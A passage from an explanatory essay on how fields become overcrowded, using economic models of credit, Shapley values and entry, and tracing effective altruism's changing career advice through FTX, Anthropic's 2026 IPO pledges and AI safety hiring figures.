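Some students have chosen related subjects instead. Data science and data analytics programmes had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025 and were growing quickly. Undergraduate engineering also grew. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) cites uncertainty about AI's effect on technology jobs as one of the reasons for changes in what people study.

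It is too early to tell whether this is a cobweb cycle. If it is, employers will run short of computer science graduates from about 2029, when the students who started in autumn 2025 finish their degrees. If AI has permanently reduced the demand for programmers, there will be no shortage, and the students who stayed away will have been right. We can't tell which is happening from enrolment figures alone, because enrolment would fall in either case.

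### Fields where pay does not move

Pay helps limit overcrowding in all these examples. When too many petroleum engineers graduate, employers can offer less, and some students notice and choose another subject. 80,000 Hours uses the same reasoning in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) to ask what one person adds by entering a field with many employers and many workers of similar skill.

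In the textbook version, one more worker lowers pay slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some other workers leave or stay out. The field gains d/(s + d) workers, where s and d measure how strongly the supply of workers and the demand for them respond to pay. If s is 8 and d is 10, the gain is about 0.56. The other 0.44 represents people the newcomer displaced, who can do something useful elsewhere. The article lists regulated pay and regulated numbers of jobs among the conditions that could make this reasoning fail.

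Charitable fields often come close to those conditions. A non-profit usually sets salaries according to its budget and what it considers fair, and doesn't cut them when it receives 300 applications instead of 100. People therefore look for other signs of where they could be useful, such as vacancies or an adviser's report that a field is short of talent. These signs can attract newcomers just as high pay does, but they are bad at discouraging people from entering a crowded field.

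Imagine a charitable field with 100 empty posts. Each year, the number of people who start training is half the number of posts still empty. Nobody leaves the field, and nobody knows how many others are in training. If training takes four years, 50 people start in each of the first four years, because all 100 posts remain empty until the first group finishes. When it does, 50 posts are still empty, so another 25 people start. The second group fills those posts a year later, by which time 225 people have started training for 100 posts.

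| Length of training | People who train for the 100 posts | People left without a post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 0 |
| 2 years | 125 | 25 |
| 3 years | 175 | 75 |
| 4 years | 225 | 125 |

Longer training makes the overshoot both slower and larger, because several years of newcomers respond to the same unfilled posts. If newcomers could subtract the people already in training from the openings, only 100 would train however long it took, which is why those numbers are worth publishing. Programmes that last a few months, like many in AI safety, should cause much less overshoot than a doctorate.

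A count of vacancies also can't fall below zero. In a labour market, pay keeps dropping as a surplus grows, so people can see that a surplus of 125 is worse than one of 25, but in the example the list of vacancies is empty in both cases. Real fields usually have some vacancies, because people retire and change jobs. An organisation with 500 staff, a tenth of whom leave each year, will advertise 50 posts a year even if it has a thousand good applicants. A newcomer who reads those advertisements could easily mistake ordinary turnover for a shortage.

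The evidence of a surplus is mostly private, because employers don't normally publish how many people applied and applicants don't normally publish their rejections. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* points out that people deciding whether to change career can't see the number of applicants or the spread of talent among them.

Reports of a shortage may also be too vague to act on. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* recounts how Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had to explain that a "talent gap" meant a community lacked particular skills, not able people, and did not mean that jobs would be easy to get. He preferred the term "skill bottlenecks". Even a student who reads such a report correctly can end up with the wrong skills, because the skills in short supply may change before they finish training. A stated number of places, like the capacity in the market-entry games,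 would help that student more if it also specified the skills and the year.

An adviser who notices the surplus can stop reporting a shortage immediately, while salaries may take years to fall. But this will mainly help people who have not yet started training. Those near the end of a long course have the same reason to continue as the petroleum students who graduated in 2017: they have already put in most of the time and money, and the qualification may still be useful elsewhere.

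## Credit, prestige and double counting

Most of the people who overfilled a field in the earlier examples lacked some important fact, such as how many others were choosing at the same time or were still in training. A field can also attract too many people when everyone knows all of this, if each member's reward is a share of what the field produces instead of the amount they add to it.

### A share of the total

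Suppose a cause with n people produces 100 × √n units of good, and each person could produce 5 units elsewhere. One more person adds about 50/√n units, which falls to 5 when there are 100 people. Anyone who joins after that would do more good elsewhere, so 100 is the best size.

Now suppose that the members share the credit equally, that they care only about their share, and that work elsewhere earns 5 units of credit. Each member gets 100/√n. With 100 members that is still 10, twice what they could get elsewhere, so more people join. People stop joining when there are 400 members and the share has fallen to 5.

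| People in the cause | Good done | What the next person adds | Credit per person | Good the members could have done elsewhere | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 9.9 | 20 | 125 | 375 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| 225 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 1,125 | 375 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 5 | 2,000 | 0 |

The 400 people produce 2,000 units, the same as if the cause had never existed. If 100 of them had worked on the cause and 300 elsewhere, they would have produced 2,500.

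Choosing in turn doesn't solve this problem. The 101st person joins even though they know exactly how many people are already there, because they will get 9.95 units of credit. They add only 4.99, and the other 4.96 comes out of the shares of the first 100 people. In a congestion game like this one, people who move one at a time still reach a stable allocation, but it no longer produces the most total good.

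The size of the overshoot depends on how fast returns diminish. If output grew almost in proportion to headcount, as n to the power 0.9, the cause would attract 2.9 times the best number of people instead of four times. The surplus would still disappear, because people keep joining as long as the average member does better than an outsider.

People who don't care about fame can make the same mistake. An altruist who estimates what they would add to a field by dividing its achievements by its headcount will choose exactly as the credit-seekers do. So will a donor who estimates what a gift would achieve by dividing a charity's past results by its past budget.

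### Fishing boats and rival firms

The standard example in economics is a fishery. In 1951 the economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island in Canada. Catches had not risen for years, although there were many more fishermen and traps, and the fishermen were poor. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), Gordon traced such problems to the fact that nobody owns the fish. Someone deciding whether to buy a boat looks at what the average boat brings in. Each new boat leaves fewer fish for the others, but its owner doesn't bear that loss, so people keep adding boats until the average catch only just covers the cost of fishing. Someone who owned the fishery and could charge for access would allow far fewer boats, the equivalent of 100 people in the example above.

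Mankiw and Whinston (1986) showed in *Free entry and social inefficiency* that firms can overcrowd a market in a similar way. Suppose each new firm pays a set-up cost, and prices stay above the cost of making one more unit. If existing firms sell less when a new one arrives, part of the newcomer's profit comes from sales the others have lost. This effect, which they call business stealing, makes entry more attractive to the firm than to society. In one of their examples, where all the firms sell the same product, the best number of firms is three, five or eight, depending on the set-up cost, but the number that enter is seven, thirteen or twenty-six respectively.

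The extra firms in that example do less harm than you would expect from their number. They waste 7.8%, 5.2% and 3.8% of the market's potential value in the three cases, partly because competition lowers prices, which benefits customers. The loss is much larger in another of their examples, where the firms behave as a cartel and sell the same total amount however many there are. One firm would be enough, but others keep entering until their set-up costs use up all the profit. When set-up costs are small, this wastes about half of the market's potential value. A cause is more like the cartel if its newcomers mostly repeat existing work, because they split the credit among more people without adding much to the total.

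Newcomers who bring something different can reverse the result. Mankiw and Whinston found that too few firms may enter when variety matters, because a firm with a new kind of product benefits customers by more than it earns from them. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) concludes that there is always too little entry if a newcomer leads existing firms to produce more instead of less. Someone who joins a cause to do what nobody there can do is therefore unlikely to contribute to an overshoot, even if the cause is large.

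### Scientists who want the prize

Some philosophers of science take nearly the opposite view of credit. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, and each wants to use the better method, so they all choose X-rays. But only the models would have worked, so the chemists never find the structure.

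Suppose a group of chemists are selfish and each wants to win a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so a chemist's chance of the prize is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. This gives some of them a reason to try the less promising method if fewer people are using it.

Kitcher's formulas show how much this can matter. Suppose 80 chemists each choose between the X-ray method and the models. If n of them choose a method, its chance of success is p × (1 − e^(−0.1n)), where p is 50% for the X-ray method and 30% for the models. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed.

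| What each chemist wants | Using X-rays | Building models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| To use the better method | 80 | 0 | 50.0% |
| To win the prize | 51 | 29 | 78.0% |
| To add most to the group's chances | 43 | 37 | 78.6% |

If all 80 people work on X-rays, each has about a 0.6% chance of the prize, while a lone person who switched to building models would have a 2.9% chance. So people switch until the split is close to the best one.

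Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, a custom that can look unfair to a team that was a week behind. Strevens argues that the custom is especially good at spreading resources over research programmes when a second discovery of the same thing is worth little, because coming second should then earn little credit.

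The truth-seekers in Kitcher's story fail because each wants to follow the best method personally, regardless of how many others already do. An altruist who asks what they would add to the group's chances does slightly better than a prize-seeker (last row of the table), so these arguments don't show that selfishness beats altruism. Kitcher recognises this kind of altruist and doubts only that real people are altruistic enough.

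Prize-seekers can also get stuck on one method. Kitcher considers methods that achieve very little until enough people work on them. Suppose each method needs 24 chemists to reach its full chance of success, and all 80 begin on X-rays. Under his formula for this case, a chemist who switched alone would have a 0.15% chance of the prize, compared with 0.63% for staying, so nobody switches. If five switched together, each would have a 0.67% chance. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once can help a field.

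The prize-seekers need to know how likely each method is to succeed with any given number of people. Kitcher calls this an idealisation of the ordinary sense that too many people are using a method. In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2011), Muldoon and Weisberg ran computer simulations with weaker assumptions than Kitcher and Strevens had made, and found that the earlier results no longer held and were reversed under some conditions. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens examined how the incentives could fail.

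Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that the defence of the priority rule assumes that findings will replicate. If they often don't, a second team that checks the result does valuable work, and the rule gives it almost no credit. Racing may also make the original work worse. In structural biology, the most competitive projects have tended to be of lower quality.

### Unfair credit that helps

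Unequal shares of credit might correct the poor choices that equal shares can cause. Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, studied researchers who choose among projects of different importance and difficulty and share the credit with anyone else who succeeds at the same project.

Suppose two researchers each choose between two projects, worth 10 and 6, and each has a 50% chance of succeeding at whichever they choose. The best plan is to take one project each, which produces 5 + 3 = 8 on average. If both choose the more important project, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, which produces 7.5 on average. But each then expects half of that in credit, 3.75, which is more than the 3 they would get from the other project, so both choose the more important one.

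One way to correct this is to exaggerate the value of the lesser project. If the community gives it credit as though it were worth 8, a researcher working on it alone expects 4, and one of the two will switch. Another way is to favour one of the researchers. Suppose one is famous and gets all the credit whenever both succeed. The unknown researcher then gets credit on the important project only by succeeding when the famous one fails, for an expected credit of 25% × 10 = 2.5. The expected credit from the lesser project is 3, so the unknown researcher chooses that one.

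Sociologists have long complained about both practices, and the tendency of famous researchers to collect more than their share of credit is known as the Matthew effect. Kleinberg and Oren proved that, in their model, suitable versions of either practice can lead selfish researchers to the best allocation. Favouring the famous works because it ranks people, and each person gets credit only for what they add, which is what those ranked above them would have missed. Kleinberg and Oren also show that equal shares may not do much harm, since they achieve 7.5 out of a possible 8, and in the model the total under equal shares is always more than half of the best possible.

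A real community would probably struggle to choose the right exaggerations. Someone would have to know the value and difficulty of every project, and a person who knew that could just tell researchers which projects to work on. The result is more useful as a warning against making credit fairer without checking how that would change which projects people choose.

### When credit spreads people out and when it crowds them

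Kitcher's chemists and the 400 people in the first example respond to credit in the same way. They differ mainly in what else they could be doing. Kitcher fixes the number of chemists at 80, an assumption he calls unreasonable at the end of his paper, and asks only how they divide.

Suppose the molecule's structure is worth 1,000 units, the credit for finding it is also worth 1,000, and any number of chemists could join the search, each leaving other work worth 5 units. The best arrangement has 23 chemists using X-rays and 18 building models. Chemists seeking the credit would keep joining until 99 were using X-rays and 59 were building models. The credit would spread them over both methods, but it would attract almost four times as many as the best arrangement has.

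Shared credit misleads people when it overstates their contribution more for one option than for another. In the first example, each person's share of the credit is twice what they add to the cause, while credit for work elsewhere equals what that work adds, so too many people join the cause. If every option's output grew with the square root of the number of people working on it, every share would be twice the contribution, and people would divide correctly among the options. For example, if one cause produces 100 × √n and another 50 × √n, 400 of 500 credit-seekers will join the first and 100 the second, which is the best split.

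The direction of the error can also depend on how much speed matters. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models researchers who can either race to solve a big problem or carry on with their usual work. In one example, three linguists could try to decode some ancient symbols. Alice is the most able, followed by Bob and then Carol. The prize is worth 20, and anyone who enters pays 4 and gives up other work. If Alice enters alone, she expects to gain 11. If Bob joins her, she expects to gain 6 and he expects to gain 1. Carol would lose by joining them, so she stays out.

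If speed doesn't matter, Bob's entry is a waste, since he gains 1 while Alice loses 5. But his entry also cuts the expected time to a solution from 0.5 to 0.33 units, which makes it worthwhile if the public loses more than 24 per unit of delay. If the public loses more than 57 per unit, Carol should enter too, but the prize is too small to attract her. A race for credit can therefore attract too few people to an urgent problem. Bergstrom and colleagues add that publishing partial results can slow research down if it leads important researchers to stay out, although most scientists believe it speeds research up.

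All of these models assume that each person receives less credit as more people join a field, but prestige may not shrink in the same way. If a field confers as much status on its thousandth member as on its tenth, as a job at a well-known AI laboratory might, crowding gives status-seekers no reason to go elsewhere, and they will behave like the chemists who all chose X-rays.

Open entry is usually the more realistic assumption for someone choosing a cause, because most people who could join have other useful things to do. Kitcher's argument applies better within a cause, where competition for credit may help keep people working on several approaches.

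### Who can claim the result

People who want to do good often try to avoid the error of average shares by counting only their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. This is the right number for a single decision when everyone else's choices are fixed. It causes trouble when several people calculate it for the same result and treat their answers as portions of that result.

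Suppose two people complete a project worth 100. If the project needed both of them, it would have failed without either one, so each can claim an impact of 100, and their claims add up to 200. If either could have done it alone, it would still have succeeded without the other, so neither can claim any impact, even though they did all the work.

| | Both are needed | Either would do |
|---|---|---|
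| Value of the result | 100 | 100 |
| Counterfactual impact of each person | 100 | 0 |
| Sum of their counterfactual impacts | 200 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each person | 50 | 50 |

The same puzzle comes up in arguments about pay. LPE Project's *You Didn't Earn That* describes a two-worker economy in which one worker's contribution equals all of the output, but that worker could contribute nothing without the other. If a worker's contribution is the difference they make to output, the second worker also contributes all of it.

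Double counting can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one donor will pay $3,000 for bed nets if another pays $2,000 to distribute them, and together they save one life. The first can claim a life for $3,000 and the second a life for $2,000. Both figures look better than the $4,000 per life of a rival programme. But buying and distributing the nets costs $5,000 per life, and the two donors would save 1.25 lives by moving all their money to the rival. Neither should move alone if the other's money would then be wasted, since even the larger donation would save only 0.75 of a life there. They will discover the better plan only if they add their costs together.

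The Shapley value divides a result among the participants so that their shares always add up to the total. Each participant's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. If the project needs both people, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 100. If either person would be enough, the first adds 100 and the second adds 0. Each person comes first in half of the orders, so each person's share is 50 in both cases.

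The Shapley value is a sensible way to share credit for something already done. Simpler rules can reward waste. Suppose two charities each supply half the nets for a campaign, but one spends half as much as the other because it found a cheaper supplier. A rule that divides credit by spending gives the thrifty charity only a third of the credit. The Shapley value gives each charity half if their nets are equally useful.

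The Shapley value is much less useful for deciding what to do next. Both projects in the table have Shapley values of 50, but they call for opposite decisions, and 50 is the wrong threshold for either one. If your partner is already committed and both of you are needed, staying is better unless you could do more than 100 units of good elsewhere. If your partner can manage alone, leaving is better as long as you could do anything useful elsewhere.

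The division of credit also depends on who counts as a participant. If a donor and a charity are both essential to a result worth 100, each gets credit for 50. If the charity's ten employees are all essential and count separately instead of as one participant, the donor gets credit for about 9 for the same work.

Another problem is that the Shapley value gives interchangeable people equal shares of the total. People who used it to decide whether to join the square-root cause would therefore keep joining until there were 400 of them, just as the credit-seekers did.

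Defenders of the Shapley value reply that counterfactual impact works only when other people's decisions are fixed, which they often aren't. Suppose three teams could each try to develop the same vaccine, which is worth $800 million. Each attempt costs $150 million and has an independent 50% chance of success. After costs, one attempt is worth $250 million on average, two are worth $300 million, and three are worth $250 million, so two teams should try.

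If each team assumes that the other two will go ahead, it counts only its 12.5% chance of being the sole success, which is worth $100 million. That is less than an attempt costs, so all three drop out and there is no vaccine. If each team instead goes by its Shapley value, it counts a third of the $700 million that three attempts would produce, or about $233 million. That is more than an attempt costs, so all three go ahead, which is too many.

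Counterfactual impact gives the right answer if the teams decide in turn. The first attempt adds $400 million and the second $200 million, both more than they cost, while a third would add only $100 million. The teams could also talk and agree that one of them will work on something else.

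## Changing advice on whether money or people are scarce

Thousands of people choosing careers can't all talk to one another, as the three vaccine teams could, so many of them rely on advisers to tell them what is scarce. Effective altruism's advisers have changed their answer several times since 2011. They first emphasised money, then people, and in 2026 some of them are asking for people who can give money away. Such a change may mean that enough people followed the old advice to fill the gap, or that the supply of money changed for reasons unrelated to the advice.

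### From earning to give to talent gaps

In its early years, 80,000 Hours was best known for promoting earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. If a charity already had plenty of good applicants, one more would add little, but a banker who gave away half their income could pay for several workers the charity couldn't otherwise afford.

Some people in the movement soon thought earning to give had become too popular. *6 common mistakes in the effective altruism community* listed reasons why members might wrongly lean towards it, and concluded that probably fewer of them should aim for it. One reader replied that this didn't follow, because whether fewer should aim for it also depended on how many members were actually earning to give, and on how useful money would be decades later, when young professionals reached their highest salaries. The objection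 was fair, because bad reasons for earning to give don't show that too many people are doing it.

According to *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, 80,000 Hours promoted the idea of "talent gaps" from 2015, partly to correct the impression that it was mainly about earning to give. The correction went too far. In *Our mistakes*, a page it updated until early 2023, 80,000 Hours says that a post discouraging most people from earning to give "created a much stronger meme than we intended".

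Money had also become less scarce, mainly because of one fortune. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna were giving away their wealth through what is now Coefficient Giving. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That averages well over $600 million a year, compared with the $20 million that a thousand people would raise by each giving $20,000 a year.

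A large new donor makes people more valuable even if nobody has followed bad advice. Suppose a field's output is √(people × money), with money counted in units of $100,000:

| | People | Units of money | One more person adds | One more unit of money adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A large donor arrives | 100 | 400 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| More people join | 400 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
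| The donor goes bankrupt | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

When the donor arrives, the value of one more person rises from one unit of money to four, so it makes sense for advisers to ask for people. If 300 people join and the donor then goes bankrupt, money becomes the scarce resource, even though the number who joined was right for the money available at the time.

Surveys of the movement's organisations also seemed to show that people were scarce. Leaders said they would need very large donations to make up for losing a recent hire. But this measured the value of someone they had already recruited and trained, and newcomers wanted to know the value of one more applicant. Suppose an organisation values each good researcher at $1 million but can train only two new ones a year. Losing one costs it $1 million, while a hundredth good applicant may add almost nothing. In a post, 80,000 Hours itself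 asked what the survey answers meant and why the organisations weren't hiring faster.

### Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round

One large employer tested the supply of talent in February 2018. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) advertised for general research analysts on its website, on the 80,000 Hours podcast and through personal contacts. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* reports that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organization's aims. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to a three-month trial and eventually hired five.

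The organisation could not assess or train people fast enough to hire more. In most cases it couldn't tell whether someone suited the work until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new, so the organisation had no finished examples to show people, and Muehlhauser thought producing those and the training materials could take years. He also suspected that several of the people it turned away could excel there in future.

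Encouraging people to apply still helped the employer. Muehlhauser thought three of the five hires each had at least a 25% chance of not applying without encouragement. But an appeal that brings in a few excellent people also brings in many who will be rejected, and they bear much of the burden. Open Philanthropy reduced that burden by paying applicants for the time they spent on its remote tests.

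### What applicants thought they had heard

In early 2019, an anonymous applicant wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about a year of failed applications to the movement's organisations. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* quotes the applicant's summary of what the movement told newcomers, which was that donations were no longer much use but people were badly needed ("We are so talent constrained"). The applicant's post received 277 karma, the forum's measure of approval, more than any other post had at the time. The votes suggest that many readers sympathised, but they don't show how many had been through the same thing.

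80,000 Hours had already tried to clear up the confusion in November 2018 with *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, which lists nine misconceptions about the term and admits that the confusion was "partly our fault". But it had begun promoting the idea three years earlier, and its other messages had been much less cautious. *Is EA bottlenecked*, a critic's timeline of 80,000 Hours' statements, includes a 2017 article that said the world "desperately needs" AI strategists.

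Many applicants were also looking in too few places. 80,000 Hours later listed among its mistakes not making it clear enough that people could find high-impact jobs outside the movement's own organisations. Government and universities were much larger employers and also lacked people with particular skills. Someone who heard that people were scarce and then applied only to organisations linked to effective altruism was competing for a small number of posts.

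### The FTX boom and collapse

By 2021 the movement had far more money than its organisations could spend well. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to its causes, and that this sum had grown much faster than the number of people. Most of it belonged to Moskovitz and to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to give, and 80,000 Hours presented him as a good example of earning to give.

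The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, possibly as much as $1 billion. Some people left well-paid jobs to start projects. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abrahamrowe (2026) recalls feeling uneasy about the influx of money and the "lowering of the bar" that came with it.

FTX went bankrupt that November, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The collapse hurt charities that had relied on promised Future Fund grants, and those that had already received money faced demands to return it, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Moskovitz's fortune also shrank in 2022, because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost about two thirds of their value. Open Philanthropy paused most new funding commitments for work on the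 long-term future, and set a higher standard for grants when it resumed.

The movement now had more people than its remaining money could support, which is the situation in the last row of the table. Funding remained scarce in some areas for years. Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, supplied more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. By early 2025 it had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many think tanks outside the United States.

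### 80,000 Hours turns to advanced AI

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It reasoned that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and that few people were working on the risks. In January 2026, it changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

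80,000 Hours said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and acknowledged that this would make other causes more neglected. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted it to keep its general service and launch the AI work under another name, because newer organisations could not quickly replace thirteen years of experience and trust. 80,000 Hours replied that it had to decide how best to use its existing staff and website, and that the site didn't convey how urgent it thought AI was.

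The organisation added that not everyone should work on AI. Readers may have given this too little weight, since they had misjudged its views before. In early 2020 the organisation asked several highly engaged members of the movement how much it valued careers in AI compared with its other long-term priorities. They thought it valued AI careers two to five times more than its staff actually did.

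### Where the Anthropic money stands

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. The price was $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Its main charitable commitments are unusually large, but little of the money can move yet:

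| Commitment | Approximate value | When it could start to move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the $83 price | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). In early December, most still can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares. The restriction can last up to 180 days, until about mid-May. Even then, many employees may give through donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but don't have to pay out a minimum each year.

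The co-founders' promises are less certain, because Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing. Their value also changes quickly. In March, Transformer estimated the same pledges at $37.8 billion, about a third of the November figure. Anyone who changed careers because of either number would be relying on the share price and on the donors still wanting to give.

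Much of the money may also go to causes that effective altruists don't favour. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large gifts to traditional charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. OpenAI's non-profit foundation holds about 26% of the company. That stake was worth about $130 billion in October, according to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026).

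### How much the field can absorb

Funders are now short of people who can decide where to send the money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal from Coefficient Giving in May 2026, says the organisation expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI work that year. It expected each new grantmaker to move at least $30 million in their first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. It had also extended the hiring deadline because too few people had applied.

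One reader recalled earlier appeals in which organisations had said they desperately needed people, then rejected the thousands who applied. The reader had therefore stopped urging friends to apply. Coefficient Giving replied that new graduates could often do general grantmaking, but that it could take only so many before it needed more experienced managers. Open Philanthropy faced much the same capacity limit in 2018, but each unfilled post now holds up tens of millions of dollars.

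The same reader named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why they still lacked money if funders had so much. Coefficient Giving declined to discuss particular groups, but said a good organisation might be short of money because it wanted other donors, because its next project fell below the funder's standard, or because it was waiting for someone to review it. So when funders say that a field can't absorb more money, they may partly mean that they can't review funding requests quickly enough.

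*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) tries to estimate how fast the main funders could grow. In 2025 GiveWell directed $418 million and Coefficient Giving more than $1 billion. Lewars doubts that any large organisation can more than double its giving in a year, which would limit the two to about $2.8 billion in 2026. At that rate they would need 25 years to give away the $70 billion from Anthropic's employees and the company's matching gifts. If they kept doubling every year, they could do it in five, but few organisations grow that fast for that long.

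Lewars wants donors to build up other grantmakers instead, and admits to a conflict of interest as head of an advisory firm that could benefit. Coefficient Giving largely agrees that the field needs others. According to Pollard, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said at a discussion in July that it might grow a lot but that there was "a great deal of room for other organizations and approaches". Lewars and Coefficient Giving disagree more about how much of the new money the largest funders should handle.

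How much money a cause can absorb depends heavily on the kind of work it involves. The cash charity GiveDirectly found that recipients' lack of mobile phones was an obstacle to rapid growth, so it has secured investment to supply many more phones, which it sells for about $15 each, usually deducting the price from the first payment. An AI safety funder that wants a new kind of organisation has to find someone able to found it, and finding many such people is much harder than supplying many phones. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* claims that the movement is "orders of magnitude" short of the organisations it needs to use the coming money. That may be true of the movement as a whole, but it is a poor guide to the shortage in any one cause.

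### Which changes followed from the advice

The surplus of job applicants in 2018 and 2019 is the clearest case of people responding to advice. 80,000 Hours had told a large audience that people were scarce, and the movement's organisations then had many more good applicants than they could hire. The shared advice and limited hiring capacity were enough to cause this without applicants copying one another. Because pay did not fall, later applicants had little sign of the surplus until rejected applicants spoke up.

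But 80,000 Hours had probably moved fewer people than it believed. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy questioned some of the people whose career changes it had reported as its biggest successes, and several gave it much less credit than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours had claimed twice as much effect as it really had on the career changes it tracked. Some people would have changed careers anyway, often because of friends or other groups in the movement. Its advice therefore explains only part of the queue, and Open Philanthropy's recruiting campaign explains some of the rest.

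The earlier shift in advice, from treating money as scarce to treating people as scarce, happened more because of Moskovitz's fortune than because too many people were earning to give. Funding was tight after 2022 mainly because of the FTX fraud and the fall in Meta's shares. Like the petroleum students who graduated after the oil price fell, people who had joined during the boom were hurt by a change they hadn't caused. But they could have guarded against it, since a movement that depends on two fortunes, one of them in cryptocurrency, should expect to lose a large part of its funding at some point.

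Both large windfalls were at least partly connected to the advice. Bankman-Fried became rich while following the movement's early recommendation to earn to give. Some of Anthropic's staff have close ties to the movement, and those who joined to work on safety now own valuable shares. Advice to work on AI may therefore have helped produce a surplus of money, although the earlier advice to seek money ended in a shortage. Nobody could have planned for either result by counting how many people were following the advice.

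80,000 Hours' 2025 decision doesn't fit the theory of overshoot well either. It had ranked AI first since 2016, and it narrowed its focus because it came to expect powerful AI much sooner, not because other causes had become crowded. Its readers may still have overfilled AI safety afterwards, depending on how many jobs and training places the field could add.

### Can an organisation demote its own cause?

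Critics argue that organisations built around a cause have reasons to keep recommending it after its marginal value has fallen. Their staff have spent years learning why the cause matters, know fewer of the arguments for other causes, and depend on it for their careers, grants and reputations. People who understand a problem well naturally want others to take it seriously, so this can happen without bad faith. Advice may be especially slow to change if the same funder supports both the adviser and much of the work on the cause, as Coefficient Giving does for 80,000 Hours and AI safety.

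80,000 Hours and GiveWell have often revised their advice in public. 80,000 Hours turned against earning to give, its most famous idea, admitted confusing people about talent gaps, and published Cotra's criticism of its results. GiveWell stopped recommending its top charity in 2013, when donors were still eager to give to it. Organisations that only wanted to protect their position would have kept quiet about much of this.

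This record is better evidence that advisers admit mistakes than that they would demote a cause. Telling people to bring skills instead of money doesn't threaten an organisation that works on AI, and 80,000 Hours has kept AI at the top of its list for a decade. That may well have been right, given how quickly AI has advanced, but a biased adviser would have done the same. GiveWell's decision is better evidence of willingness to demote a cause because it cost a favoured charity money, though GiveWell compares many charities and could recommend another.

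80,000 Hours said in 2025 that it would identify signs that its new strategy was going wrong, and would need fairly strong reasons to change course. The most useful sign of crowding would be the field passing a limit set in advance, such as the number of newcomers AI safety can employ or train in a year. If applications kept rising after that and the advice stayed the same, outsiders would have much better reason to suspect bias.

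## AI safety hiring from 2022 to 2026

Nobody knows how many newcomers AI safety can employ in a year. People who try to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe work in charities, universities, governments and AI companies, and no one keeps a register of them. Estimates of how crowded the field is rely on rough headcounts and figures from training programmes.

### How many people work in the field

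*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations and estimates their staff in full-time equivalents, which count part-time workers as fractions of a full-time worker. The total for 2025 is about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. The same author counted 400 for 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work, so the total grew by about 40% a year.

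Part of that growth probably comes from better counting, because the author included more organisations the second time. In the 2025 list alone, technical staff grew by only 21% a year and other staff by about 30%. But these lower rates are calculated as if every organisation has had its present staff since it opened. Google DeepMind's 30 technical safety researchers therefore count from 2010, which makes the early field look bigger than it was and its growth look slower.

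The 2025 total is probably too low. The author estimated each organisation's size from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, and calls the results intuitive guesses. One reader noticed that the new list raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the current count might be too low by 50–100% for the same reason.

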